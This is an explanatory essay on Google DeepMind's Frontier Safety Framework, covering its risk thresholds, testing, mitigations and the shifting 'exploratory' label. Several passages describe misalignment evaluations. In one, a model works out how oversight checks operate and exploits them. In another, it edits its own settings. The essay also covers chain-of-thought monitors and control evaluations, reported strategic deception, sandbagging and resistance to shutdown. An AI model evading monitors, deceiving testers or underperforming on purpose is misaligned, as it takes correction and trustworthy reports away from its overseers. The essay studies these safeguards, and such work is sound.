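# Google DeepMind's presentation of its Frontier Safety Framework as exploratory research

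## What the Frontier Safety Framework is and how it works

The Frontier Safety Framework is a document in which Google sets out when its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models could help cause severe harm, how it tests whether a model has reached that point, and what it does when one has. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the first version in May 2024 and the fourth, version 3.1, in April 2026. The framework covers very large-scale harm from weapons attacks, major cyber attacks, mass manipulation, and AI systems that escape human control or speed up AI research faster than society can adjust. Google handles other risks under its AI Principles, its general statement of how it intends to develop and use AI.

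Other developers have similar documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. It dates from when version 3.0 of Google's framework was current.

Google has described its framework from the start as exploratory, based on early research and likely to change a good deal. That description is somewhat at odds with the framework's purpose. Researchers are expected to change their minds when the evidence changes, but when a company decides whether a product is safe enough to release, outsiders want to know beforehand what it will do. To work out what the exploratory label implies, a reader first needs to know the framework's parts and how they connect.

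### Who wrote it, and which models it covers

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Team coordinated work on the first version of the framework, with contributions from other parts of the company. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) also gave the team the task of advancing the science of risk assessment and refining the framework as knowledge improved. They thought that then-current models did not pose these risks, and aimed to have the framework fully implemented by early 2025.

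Google DeepMind lists four versions on its website: 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) and 3.1 (17 April 2026). When version 2.0 came out, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it had already used the framework in evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced version 3.0 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, and Google announced 3.1 seven months later in a short addition to the same post. Version 3.1 was still the newest on 23 September 2026, when Rijo (2026) described it for the trade press in *Google raises security to level 2+*. The contents pages of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, list assessments against the same two kinds of threshold used in version 3.1.

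It is not entirely clear which part of Google is responsible for the framework. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, observes that version 3.1 refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that in August 2026 Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs.

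The framework applies to frontier models, a term that ordinarily means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The glossary of version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that is trained on a large body of data, can do a wide range of tasks, has "high-impact capabilities", and comes near or exceeds other Google models in reasoning and in agentic ability, meaning the ability to pursue a goal through many steps. Because the comparison is with Google's own models, a model can count as frontier without leading the industry. Google also treats successive versions as one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. This matters for testing because the fullest round of tests comes before a model's first release.

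### Risk domains and thresholds

Version 3.1 of Google's framework divides the dangers into four risk domains. Three concern misuse, where a person uses the model to do damage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. The fourth combines machine learning research and development (ML R&D) with misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people who run it. The framework covers ML R&D because a model that does it very well could lead to more powerful models, and with them other dangers, before society is ready to manage them.

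Within each domain, Google sets at least one Critical Capability Level (CCL), a level of ability at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To find it, Google's staff trace the foreseeable paths by which a model could bring about severe harm, then identify the minimum set of abilities the model would need to contribute to that harm. Because a CCL describes a model without safeguards, a model that has reached one is not necessarily dangerous in the form that customers use.

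Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds that mark a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm. Google doesn't define "significant" or "severe" any further, and the GovAI post calls for a clearer distinction between them. So far there are two TCLs, one for CBRN and one for misalignment.

The table lists all seven thresholds. "Uplift" means the extra help a model gives someone compared with a world without generative AI. The security levels come from a scale that RAND, an American research institute, devised for protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Higher levels mean stronger protection.

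| Risk domain | Threshold | What it marks | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Uplift TCL | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | None stated |
| CBRN | Uplift level 1 (CCL) | Uplift to the same actors that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber | Uplift level 1 (CCL) | Uplift in high-impact cyber attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
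| Harmful manipulation | Level 1 (CCL, "exploratory") | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings, with added expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| ML R&D and misalignment | Stealth and situational awareness (TCL) | Enough grasp of its own situation, and enough skill at evading basic oversight, that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control | None stated |
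| ML R&D and misalignment | ML R&D acceleration level 1 (CCL) | The model has already helped to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Level 3 |
| ML R&D and misalignment | ML R&D automation level 1 (CCL) | Ability to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | Level 4 |

A model reaches the acceleration level only after the acceleration has happened, whereas every other threshold describes something a model could do.

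### Testing

Google runs early warning evaluations, which test how close a model is to a particular CCL or TCL. The testers try to draw out the model's full capabilities. They may connect it to other software or allow it more computing time per answer, since people who later build on the model or abuse it will do the same.

Google conducts a full round of this testing, called a critical capability assessment, before the first external release of each new frontier model. It can skip the assessment for a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the reviewers would accept the risk even assuming the model had reached a threshold. For later versions, staff first check the version's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and sometimes run a shortened set of early warning evaluations. They repeat the full assessment if the version is materially more capable and the gain could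 undermine the earlier reasons for judging the risk acceptable.

For the ML R&D levels, Google may also draw on its own experience of how much AI is speeding up its research. Google DeepMind reasons that in other domains, outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the testers did, but it doubts anyone will put significantly more effort into ML R&D than Google does.

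A model could still improve past a CCL between one full assessment and the next. To guard against this, Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, drawing on test results, expert opinion and other information. When a model crosses the threshold, staff and, where needed, outside experts assess how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, which usually consists of the mitigations for that CCL. If they find the CCL is still distant and the risk acceptable, they may plan to move the alert threshold instead.

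Alert thresholds and TCLs both lie below a CCL, but a model can reach one without the other. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model card (a public summary of a model's properties and test results) for a model from August 2026, gives an example. In the CBRN tests, the model gave experts a modest advantage over searching the web, and some of them got accurate and usable information from it throughout both test scenarios. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold for the CBRN CCL. Yet it also ruled out the CBRN TCL "with reasonable confidence", because the model lacked the expert depth to carry the most important scenarios through to the end. This would be very strange if the two markers were points on one scale, since the model would have reached the higher point and missed the lower. They probably measure different things: an alert threshold identifies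 test results that call for a closer look, while a TCL concerns the harm a model could really help to cause.

### Mitigations and the decision to release

Google sorts mitigations, the measures that lower risk, into two categories. Security mitigations protect a model's weights from theft and tampering, since someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards and use the model's full abilities. For the misuse CCLs, Google recommends level 2+, which is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. Google's examples include background checks for staff with sensitive access, mock attacks by skilled teams, and round-the-clock security monitoring.

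Deployment mitigations limit what users can do with a model, or what the model can do on its own. To guard against misuse, Google may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its use, close accounts, verify users, fix jailbreaks (tricks for getting around the model's refusals), and pay outsiders to report weaknesses. To guard against misalignment, it may restrict the tools and systems the model can reach, monitor and audit its behaviour, and train it further to follow human intentions.

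Google assesses the residual risk, meaning the danger that remains after these steps, for every model at a TCL or CCL. It attacks its own safeguards and estimates how likely misuse is and how bad it would be. It also considers the scale of the release and past incidents. For misuse, it considers marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what other publicly available models already make possible. If a rival's model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk.

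When a model reaches a CCL, the assessment also needs a safety case, which is a reviewable argument that Google has reduced the severe risks at that CCL to an acceptable level. The safety case might combine the results of attacks on the safeguards with evidence about who will have access and how often people have tried to misuse similar models.

Risk acceptance is the final decision, and the conditions differ by threshold:

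- A model below every CCL and TCL counts as acceptable for further development and release.
- A model at a misuse threshold needs an acceptable residual risk before external release, though not before use inside Google.
- A model at an ML R&D CCL needs an acceptable residual risk before external release and also before high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure.
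- A model at the stealth and situational awareness TCL must meet the same condition as one at an ML R&D CCL, unless Google finds it very unlikely that the model has the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

A model that reaches any threshold also needs adequate security for its weights. Google can meet this requirement by reaching the recommended security level, where there is one, or by judging the existing protection adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. It can also conclude that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

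A hypothetical new model shows how version 3.1 works. Before the model's first public release, Google's testers run the early warning evaluations in all four domains, with tools and extra computing time. The model stays well below the alert thresholds for CBRN, manipulation, and ML R&D and misalignment, but crosses the one for cyber. Specialists inside the company and a few from outside study the results more closely and conclude that the model has reached the cyber CCL. Security staff raise the protection of its weights to level 2+. Meanwhile, safety staff train the model to refuse requests for help with serious attacks, set up account monitoring, and have testers try to break the safeguards, then repair any weaknesses and test again. They write a residual risk assessment and a safety case. Both go to what Google calls "the appropriate governance function", an internal body that reviews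 the evidence, finds the residual risk acceptable and approves the release. After release, Google watches for incidents and sends any material change to the safety case back to the same reviewers. A few months later, further training produces an improved version. Staff check whether its abilities have grown enough to undermine the reasons for the first approval, and if they have, testing starts again from the early warning evaluations.

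## What Google DeepMind means by "exploratory"

Google DeepMind called its whole framework "exploratory" when it introduced the steps in that example in 2024, though they look like settled company procedure. It now uses the word for only one threshold, which follows the same rules as the neighbouring thresholds.

### How Google has described the whole document

On the first page of version 1.0, Google DeepMind wrote that the framework "is exploratory and based on preliminary research", and hoped that this research would "contribute to and benefit from the broader scientific conversation". The company was "piloting" the document and expected it to "evolve substantially". These descriptions were fair, because Google DeepMind still had to define its early warning evaluations. It had drawn up separate scales of security and deployment measures but hadn't decided which steps applied to each CCL.

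Version 2.0 followed in February 2025, less than nine months later. Google DeepMind again called the framework "exploratory and based on early research", but left out the hope about a scientific conversation and now described some of its mitigations as "recommendations for the industry collectively". By this time the framework was closer to a working procedure than the May 2024 pilot had been. Every misuse CCL had a recommended security level, an internal body had to approve a safety case before general release, and Google had already used the framework on Gemini 2.0.

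Google DeepMind called the whole framework "exploratory" for sixteen months, then dropped the word in version 3.0 and wrote only that the framework "is based on early and evolving research". It repeated that sentence in version 3.1. Google gave no reason for removing the word. Flynn and colleagues mentioned lessons from implementing the earlier versions, and a company may feel that it can't keep calling a procedure exploratory after using it to clear products for release.

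The absence of the word "exploratory" makes little practical difference and is very weak evidence of how firm the rules are. In all four versions, Google expects the framework to evolve substantially, and in every version since 2.0 it also says it may change its approach.

### Three senses of the word

Google has used "exploratory" in three senses, and they have very different consequences for a model that is nearly ready for release:

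- A provisional document: Google may rewrite any part of the framework later, but the current version applies until then.
- A provisional risk domain: Google considers the research on one danger to be young, so it expects to redraw the thresholds for that danger in particular.
- An illustrative threshold: Google publishes a threshold to show its thinking, and a model that reaches it sets off no required step.

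Versions 1.0 and 2.0 were provisional, but Google did not cite the exploratory nature of either as a reason to skip a step. In version 1.0, it wrote that it would put deployment or development on hold, or add further protocols, if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before suitable mitigations were ready.

Version 3.0 contains a provisional domain, harmful manipulation, and a set of illustrative thresholds for misalignment. Google called its approach to each exploratory and gave much the same reason, that the field was nascent. But it left misalignment off its list of risk domains, citing "its exploratory nature" in a footnote, and set no security level or acceptance criteria for it. It put harmful manipulation on the list, with both a security level and acceptance criteria. Readers have to check the acceptance criteria to know whether an exploratory threshold has any force.

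### What happened to misalignment

In version 1.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind listed misaligned AI among the issues for future versions. The closest threshold was Autonomy level 1, for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind classed that as a misuse risk. It removed the autonomy domain in version 2.0, explaining that a new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk.

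Google called that section "Deceptive Alignment", meaning the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. It offered no opinion on how likely this was. The section had two CCLs, both about instrumental reasoning, which is the ability to work out what steps will serve a goal:

- Instrumental Reasoning Level 1: nearly the same threshold as today's stealth and situational awareness TCL, at which Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.
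- Instrumental Reasoning Level 2: Google cannot detect or rule this out even while it monitors what the model writes, including its working notes.

For a model at Level 1, Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. For Level 2, Google listed "Future work" under mitigation.

The levels depend on which of two arguments a developer can make for releasing a model. Below Level 1, the developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to do substantial damage. At Level 1, the developer has to argue that the monitor would catch the model if it tried to do such damage. To support that claim, testers run a control evaluation, in which they attack the monitoring to see whether it would hold against a hostile model. Once the monitor can no longer pass this evaluation, neither argument works and the model has reached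 Level 2. This is an unusually definite threshold for an exploratory section. However, Google didn't make any of it a rule for its own releases. It wrote about what AI developers "should" do and what it expected its own approach to look like in future.

In version 3.0, Google kept both instrumental reasoning levels but softened almost all the text about them. It had called monitoring "an effective mitigation" and now called it "one possible mitigation". It also cut the passage on safety cases and control evaluations and labeled the whole section "illustrative only". As a result, Google would accept a model that had reached no CCL and set conditions for a model at a misuse or ML R&D CCL, but it had no rule for a model that had reached only an instrumental reasoning level.

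The press read the change very differently. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) presented the danger of models blocking their own shutdown as one of the new threats in version 3.0. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* said Google had expanded its approach to misalignment "beyond exploratory measures". This reading is understandable. In announcing version 3.0, Flynn and colleagues attributed the exploratory approach to the previous version, then described new protocols for models that speed up AI research. These protocols covered misalignment as well as misuse, because Google would probably build such models into its own AI development. But they belonged to the ML R&D domain, and the misalignment section still had "Exploratory Approach" in its title.

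Google tested models against the illustrative thresholds anyway. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) includes eleven tests of situational awareness and four of stealth. In one stealth test, the model plays a customer support agent who can close tickets faster by breaking the rules, while a separate system makes occasional checks and penalises violations. To get the best score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and exploit them. In one awareness test, the model's settings allow only short outputs but the task needs a long one, so the model has to notice the limit and edit the settings. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests, and Google reported that the model had reached neither level.

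Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's specialists replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. Its scores on an illustrative threshold were therefore part of Google's reason for not worrying about the finding. If the model had done well on the same tests, Google would have lost that reason, and its framework contained no rule for what to do in that case.

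Version 3.1 filled the hole for the lower level and removed the upper one.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of misalignment | "Exploratory section" | "Illustrative only" | Part of a full risk domain, with ML R&D |
| Lower threshold | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 (CCL) | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 (CCL) | Stealth and situational awareness (TCL) |
| Response at the lower threshold | Automated monitoring in high-stakes deployments | Automated monitoring as one possibility, in high-stakes internal use | Periodic residual risk assessments, with more safeguards if the risk of internal use is unacceptable |
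| Threshold for a model that defeats monitoring | Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 (CCL) | Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 (CCL) | None |
| Acceptance criteria | None | None | Acceptable residual risk, or a model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies |
| Recommended security level | None | None | None |

In practice, this was a promotion for the lower threshold. Google barely changed the definition, replacing an ability "to work out and use" details of the model's deployment with an ability "to discover and use" them. But a model that reaches the threshold now has to meet conditions before external release and before high-risk use inside Google, which version 3.0 did not require.

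However, the threshold now ranks lower. It was a CCL, which marked a possible route to severe harm, and is now a TCL, which marks significant harm. Google doesn't require a safety case for a TCL. The lower rank is reasonable, even though a model that reaches the threshold might significantly undermine human control. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind argued that a model needs only basic situational awareness to cause severe harm through sabotage, but that it needs stealth on a par with the best humans. The TCL requires only enough stealth to get around basic oversight.

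The same argument makes the loss of Level 2 harder to defend. If severe harm takes exceptional stealth, the threshold for severe misalignment risk ought to be where a model's stealth becomes exceptional, and Level 2 was the only threshold near that point. Google now relies on the ML R&D CCLs to mark where misalignment could become severe, but these measure how useful a model is for AI research, and a model might learn to evade its monitors well before it could replace a research team. Google could reply that an evasive model is most dangerous when it is doing important research with little supervision, which is the situation the ML R&D CCLs are meant to cover. It could add that its residual risk assessments may consider its defences against misaligned models, so a failing monitor ought to show up there. Both replies have some merit, but a failing monitor would now be one consideration in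 an internal assessment, whereas before it would have meant that the model had crossed a published threshold.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI team member, calls the surviving threshold's definition "notably vague" because Google doesn't specify which evaluations would show that a model has reached it. The paper says this is arguably the most important TCL to get right. The vagueness can also work against Google, because the test is whether Google can rule out a loss of control. If its staff are in real doubt, they should count the model as having reached the threshold.

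Google has at least given the subject more space since then. The contents pages of its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon list misalignment under "Loss of Control", with assessments against both CCLs and TCLs. They also list a separate overall assessment of loss-of-control risks, which is about ten pages long and includes a section on its assumptions.

### Harmful manipulation, still exploratory

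When Google added harmful manipulation in version 3.0, it warned that the research was nascent, that both the CCL and its own assessment of the risk were exploratory, and that it might change them substantially. It repeated the warning word for word in version 3.1, and the CCL's name still includes "exploratory".

Yet the manipulation threshold has everything that the illustrative ones lacked. In version 3.0, Google recommended security level 2 for manipulation, CBRN and cyber, and in version 3.1 it raised all three to level 2+. It decided against anything more expensive for manipulation because it expects the harm to unfold fairly slowly and thinks society has other defences. A model that reaches the manipulation CCL must meet the same requirements for its safety case and residual risk as one that reaches the CBRN CCL.

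Google also does real testing. For Gemini 3 Pro, it recruited 610 people online. Some talked with a chatbot that was told to persuade them of a particular position and given manipulative techniques it could use. The rest read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. Researchers measured how much people's opinions changed and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but its advantage was not significantly larger than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and the results were far below the alert threshold.

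Google then did much more research but kept the label. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, described nine studies with over 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. They included simulated investment decisions and choices between dietary supplements, and the AI was least effective on health topics. Success in one area did not predict success in another. This is a decent reason to keep calling the CCL exploratory, because Google defines it by a model's power to change beliefs in "identified high stakes contexts". If manipulative skill doesn't carry over between contexts, a low score on investments is weak evidence about elections. King also warned that behaviour in a controlled study need not predict behaviour outside it. Three weeks later, Google published version 3.1, which kept the label and raised the recommended security.

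By October 2026, manipulation was the most thoroughly documented of the misuse domains, at least by page count. According to the table of contents of the Gemini 4 Argon report, its CCL assessment takes up about eleven pages, compared with five for CBRN and two for cyber. Page counts are a crude measure, and a new method takes more explaining, but the domain was clearly more than a placeholder.

The "exploratory" label does not change the rules. Google uses it to indicate how sure it is that the threshold is in the right place, and to warn that the threshold may change. The warning adds little, since Google expects its other misuse thresholds to change too. It could become useful to Google if the company ever narrows or withdraws the threshold, because it will have given advance notice.

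Google doesn't explain why version 3.0 treated two exploratory domains so differently. A plausible reason is that it already had a response to one of them. Misuse of a manipulative model calls for the same measures that Google uses against other misuse, but for a model that could defeat its monitors, Google had only a research programme. If that is right, "exploratory" was a poor guide to how well Google understood a danger, and how Google treated a domain depended on whether it had a response.

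### From technical report to company policy

Over the same two years, the framework became a different kind of document. Version 1.0 looks like a research laboratory's paper. It is seven pages long, its file name includes "technical report", and it ends with future work and acknowledgements. Google DeepMind named eight people who developed it and seven who led the effort, among them Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, and thanked METR for its expertise.

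By version 2.0, Google had taken up several items from the future work section, including misalignment, chemical and nuclear risks, and the matching of CCLs to security levels. Version 2.0's new list acknowledged two problems that Google couldn't yet solve. One was how to handle models at Instrumental Reasoning Level 2. The other was that powerful ML R&D models might need measures beyond security and deployment mitigations. Google also thanked outside reviewers who work on AI safety, including Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the UK AI Safety Institute. But version 2.0 already had some features of a policy, including a governance section that named the responsible internal councils and a record of versions and corrections, even one for a wrong link.

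In version 3.0, Google removed the future work, the acknowledgements and the authors' names. It added a cover, numbered sections, and a process for reviewing whether the framework was still suitable and whether Google had adhered to it. A technical report would not normally include an adherence review. Version 3.1 is twenty pages long and adds a change log, a glossary, and a one-paragraph governance section that names no council. Rijo, writing for advertising professionals, calls the framework a "rulebook".

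Most of this is an improvement for outsiders who need to know the rules, because defined terms and a dated change log make it easier to notice when a company has altered its position. The log is incomplete, however. Google records that it merged misalignment with ML R&D and gave the new TCL an acceptance process, but not that it removed Instrumental Reasoning Level 2. Rijo also points out that the log refers to CBRN tracked levels in the plural, though the document defines only one.

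Losing the future work section matters more than losing the names. Google still admits in general terms that its research is early and marks manipulation as uncertain, but it no longer lists the particular problems it has not solved. In the February 2025 framework, Google acknowledged that it had no answer for a model that evades monitoring and was looking for one. Since April 2026, the framework has contained neither that admission nor the threshold it referred to.

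A later reorganisation went in the same direction. The responsibility team that Google was moving out of DeepMind in August 2026 did much of this work. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report for a Russian technology site, describes its members as specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and says they are moving to the unit that deals with public policy and the authorities. Google had changed the form of the document almost a year earlier, so the move can't have caused that change.

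### The public web page

Google writes with much more confidence for the general public. On its frontier safety web page, Google DeepMind calls the framework "a rigorous, proactive system designed to keep our AI models safe" and writes that the protocols "ensure" that Google's leading models stay reliable, go through thorough testing and respect human values.

Those claims are too strong for a framework that Google expects to change substantially, and too broad. The framework covers severe harm, and since version 3.1 significant harm, from a short list of causes. A model that regularly gives people wrong answers about their taxes is unreliable, but it could pass every test in the framework. The claim about human values is also a stretch. Dragan and colleagues introduced version 1.0 as a complement to Google's alignment research, and that research, not the framework, trained models to act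 in accordance with human values.

In announcing the framework, Dragan and colleagues called it exploratory, but a few paragraphs later wrote that measures like it "will ensure our practices continue to meet" the commitments in the AI Principles. In Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company advertised "an industry leading approach to deceptive alignment risk". In version 2.0 itself, published the same day, it called that approach exploratory and "one possible approach". Both descriptions can be true, since a tentative method may well lead an industry in which few companies have any method. But someone who read only the announcement would think the work was further along. In its February report on responsible AI, Google (2026) used more careful wording, describing its frameworks as a way of managing "more nascent risks". That phrase presents the risks as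 new, but not Google's methods for managing them.

Where the texts disagree, the framework is the better guide to what Google will do, because it contains the procedure, and the web page refers readers to it for details. Some of the framework's claims are unhedged, however. In both version 3.0 and version 3.1, Google writes that its approach to testing lets it "ensure" that it properly identifies and mitigates any severe risk. In version 3.0, the first without the exploratory label, Google also said it believed it could "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risks. In version 3.1, it removed the word "reliably" from that sentence.

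## The claim that the thresholds rest on scientific evidence

Google can keep its promises about severe risk only if it can tell when a model has become dangerous, and it presents this as a matter of science. Flynn and colleagues described a "scientific and evidence-based approach" to staying ahead of AI risks when they announced version 3.0. A CCL needs evidence that a model has a certain ability and that the ability would lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind has done serious experiments on what its models can do, but it relies mostly on expert judgement about whether those abilities would lead to severe harm.

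### From a harm to a threshold

Google DeepMind uses threat modelling to trace the paths to severe harm. Version 1.0 shows this best because it gives a short rationale beside every CCL. For biology, Google DeepMind reasoned that many dangerous agents are out of reach of non-experts, who don't know how much harm the agents could do or how to get and use them. A language model could fill that gap by suggesting plausible attacks or giving detailed instructions. The CCL was therefore the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. A non-expert doesn't need a model that can invent new agents, so Google DeepMind put that ability in a separate CCL for models that help experts.

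This is what Google means by the "minimal set of capabilities" for a harm. If the set includes a capability attackers don't need, a dangerous model might lack it and stay below the threshold. A fairly harmless model will cross the threshold if the set omits a capability they do need.

The method also depends on finding all the important paths. Google accepts any model below every threshold because, according to version 3.1, such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. That doesn't follow if Google's staff have overlooked a path. Google says it keeps looking for new risk domains, and it added harmful manipulation only in version 3.0.

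The evidence for the paths themselves is thin. To model CBRN threats for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind drew on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of its own specialists. It called the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical and empirical data, and used them to rank scenarios and get a rough idea of scale. This is a sensible use of weak evidence, since nobody can run an experiment on a mass-casualty attack and asking experts is better than guessing. But the framework includes neither the surveys nor the estimates, so readers can follow the reasoning for a threshold but can't check the evidence behind it. The GovAI post on version 3.1 likewise suggests that Google could better justify its thresholds.

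### What the experiments measure

Google has much better evidence about what its models can do. Its technical report on the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), covers tests of hacking, persuasion and deception, self-proliferation (getting resources and improving itself without help) and situational awareness. The models solved entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those that needed longer planning. In the awareness tests, researchers gave the models a reason to modify the systems they were running on, but without hints the models generally failed to notice that they could. These results are out of date, since Gemini 3 Pro later solved some of Google's awareness tests.

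Two later papers show how far the research has come and where it stops.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, tried to connect test scores with real attacks. They began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence staff, and picked seven representative types of attack, including phishing and malware. For each type they looked for bottlenecks, the steps that take attackers the most time, money or skill, on the theory that AI is most dangerous when it makes these steps much easier. They then chose 50 hacking challenges that exercised those steps. An outside firm, Pattern Labs, had kept the challenges private, so the model could not have seen them in training. In each challenge, the model had up to 30 commands to find a hidden piece of text.

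Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50:

| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 8 | 4 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 1 |

The model did best at avoiding detection, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, with about 6%. It often made simple syntax errors or kept trying small variations on a plan that wasn't working. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. These results are also out of date, because within months Google reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) an increase in cyber ability large enough to call for a response plan.

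The method has held up better than the score. One of the cyber CCLs in force at the time covered models that could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, and a study of attack costs is what such a threshold needs. But the main results are solve rates, and there is no obvious way to convert eleven solved challenges into a percentage reduction in the cost of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledged that quantifying the costs of each step is "subjective and context-dependent".

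The manipulation research is the most ambitious of Google's published work in this area. King's nine studies come from Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, who tested Gemini 3 Pro. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave their opinion again. They then had chances to act on it, for instance by giving up part of a small bonus. Researchers assigned them at random to one of three groups:

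- One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Another talked to a model with a hidden goal but no such instructions, which the researchers had also told not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- A control group read cards with one-sided arguments and had no contact with an AI.

The researchers measured separately how often a model tries to manipulate and how often it succeeds. In the public policy studies, they had another AI model check the responses for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. The model told to manipulate used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% for the model given only a goal. Yet the two models were about equally good at changing people's minds on policy questions, and both did better than the cards. On investments, the instructions to manipulate helped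 on only one of four measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and attacks on an opposing group with more.

This is useful science because it shows that Google can't use a count of manipulative phrases as an early warning. Counting phrases would be far cheaper than recruiting ten thousand people, but the count did not track the effect on participants. Akbulut and colleagues also found that results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every comparison, so a reassuring result in one country is weak evidence about another.

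However, none of this shows how close a model is to the manipulation CCL. That threshold requires "additional expected harm at severe scale", while the studies used invented investment funds, invented supplements and bonuses of a few dollars, because it would be unethical to harm participants on purpose. They also tested only one-to-one text conversations, not the manipulation of groups or whole societies. Inferring severe harm from a shift in opinion among paid volunteers still requires estimating how many people a manipulator would reach, how long the effect would last, and how well society would resist.

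The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google DeepMind helped to found, has a vocabulary for these differences. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* distinguishes three common approaches:

- Relative assessments compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe.
- Bottleneck assessments check for particular skills that experts think stand between an attacker and severe harm.
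- Threat simulations have people attempt a large part of a realistic attack, with and without the model's help.

The cyber paper assesses bottlenecks, the steps that attackers need help with. If a model can't do such a step, it probably won't help attackers much, provided the experts picked the right step. Even if the model can do it, the attack may still fail for other reasons. Test results are therefore better at showing that a model is below a CCL than at showing that it has reached one.

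A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. The Forum warns of "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Google has started to take this seriously. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has a separate heading for deliberate underperformance in its CBRN chapter.

### The safety buffer

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every time their effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main training run. It planned to design the early warning evaluations so that a model would trigger them while it was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, away from a CCL.

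Effective compute measures different kinds of progress on one scale. Developers can improve a model by training it with more computing power, making it larger, giving it more data or finding better algorithms. Researchers convert these improvements to the same scale using scaling laws, which describe how each input relates to a model's performance. If a developer triples the computing power and finds a method that gets twice as much out of each calculation, effective compute grows sixfold. Google estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. That fits the common practice of increasing a model's size and its training data in proportion, since compute then grows with the square of the model's size and the square root of 6 is about 2.4.

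Suppose a model would reach the cyber CCL at 600 units of effective compute, so the warning has to go off by 100 units. Google tests the model at 90 units and gets no warning. The next test is due at 6 × 90 = 540 units, before the model reaches the CCL. Because the buffer is at least as large as the interval between tests, any model that gets through a test without a warning will be tested again before it reaches the CCL. If Google tested only after every tenfold increase, the next test would come at 900 units, after the model had crossed the CCL.

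If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it takes a little over nine months to grow 6x (12 × log 6 ÷ log 10). If it grows thirtyfold a year, it takes a little over six. A buffer measured in compute adjusts for this, because faster growth brings the next test forward. The fine-tuning buffer is fixed at three months, so a model will improve more in that time when fine-tuning methods are improving quickly.

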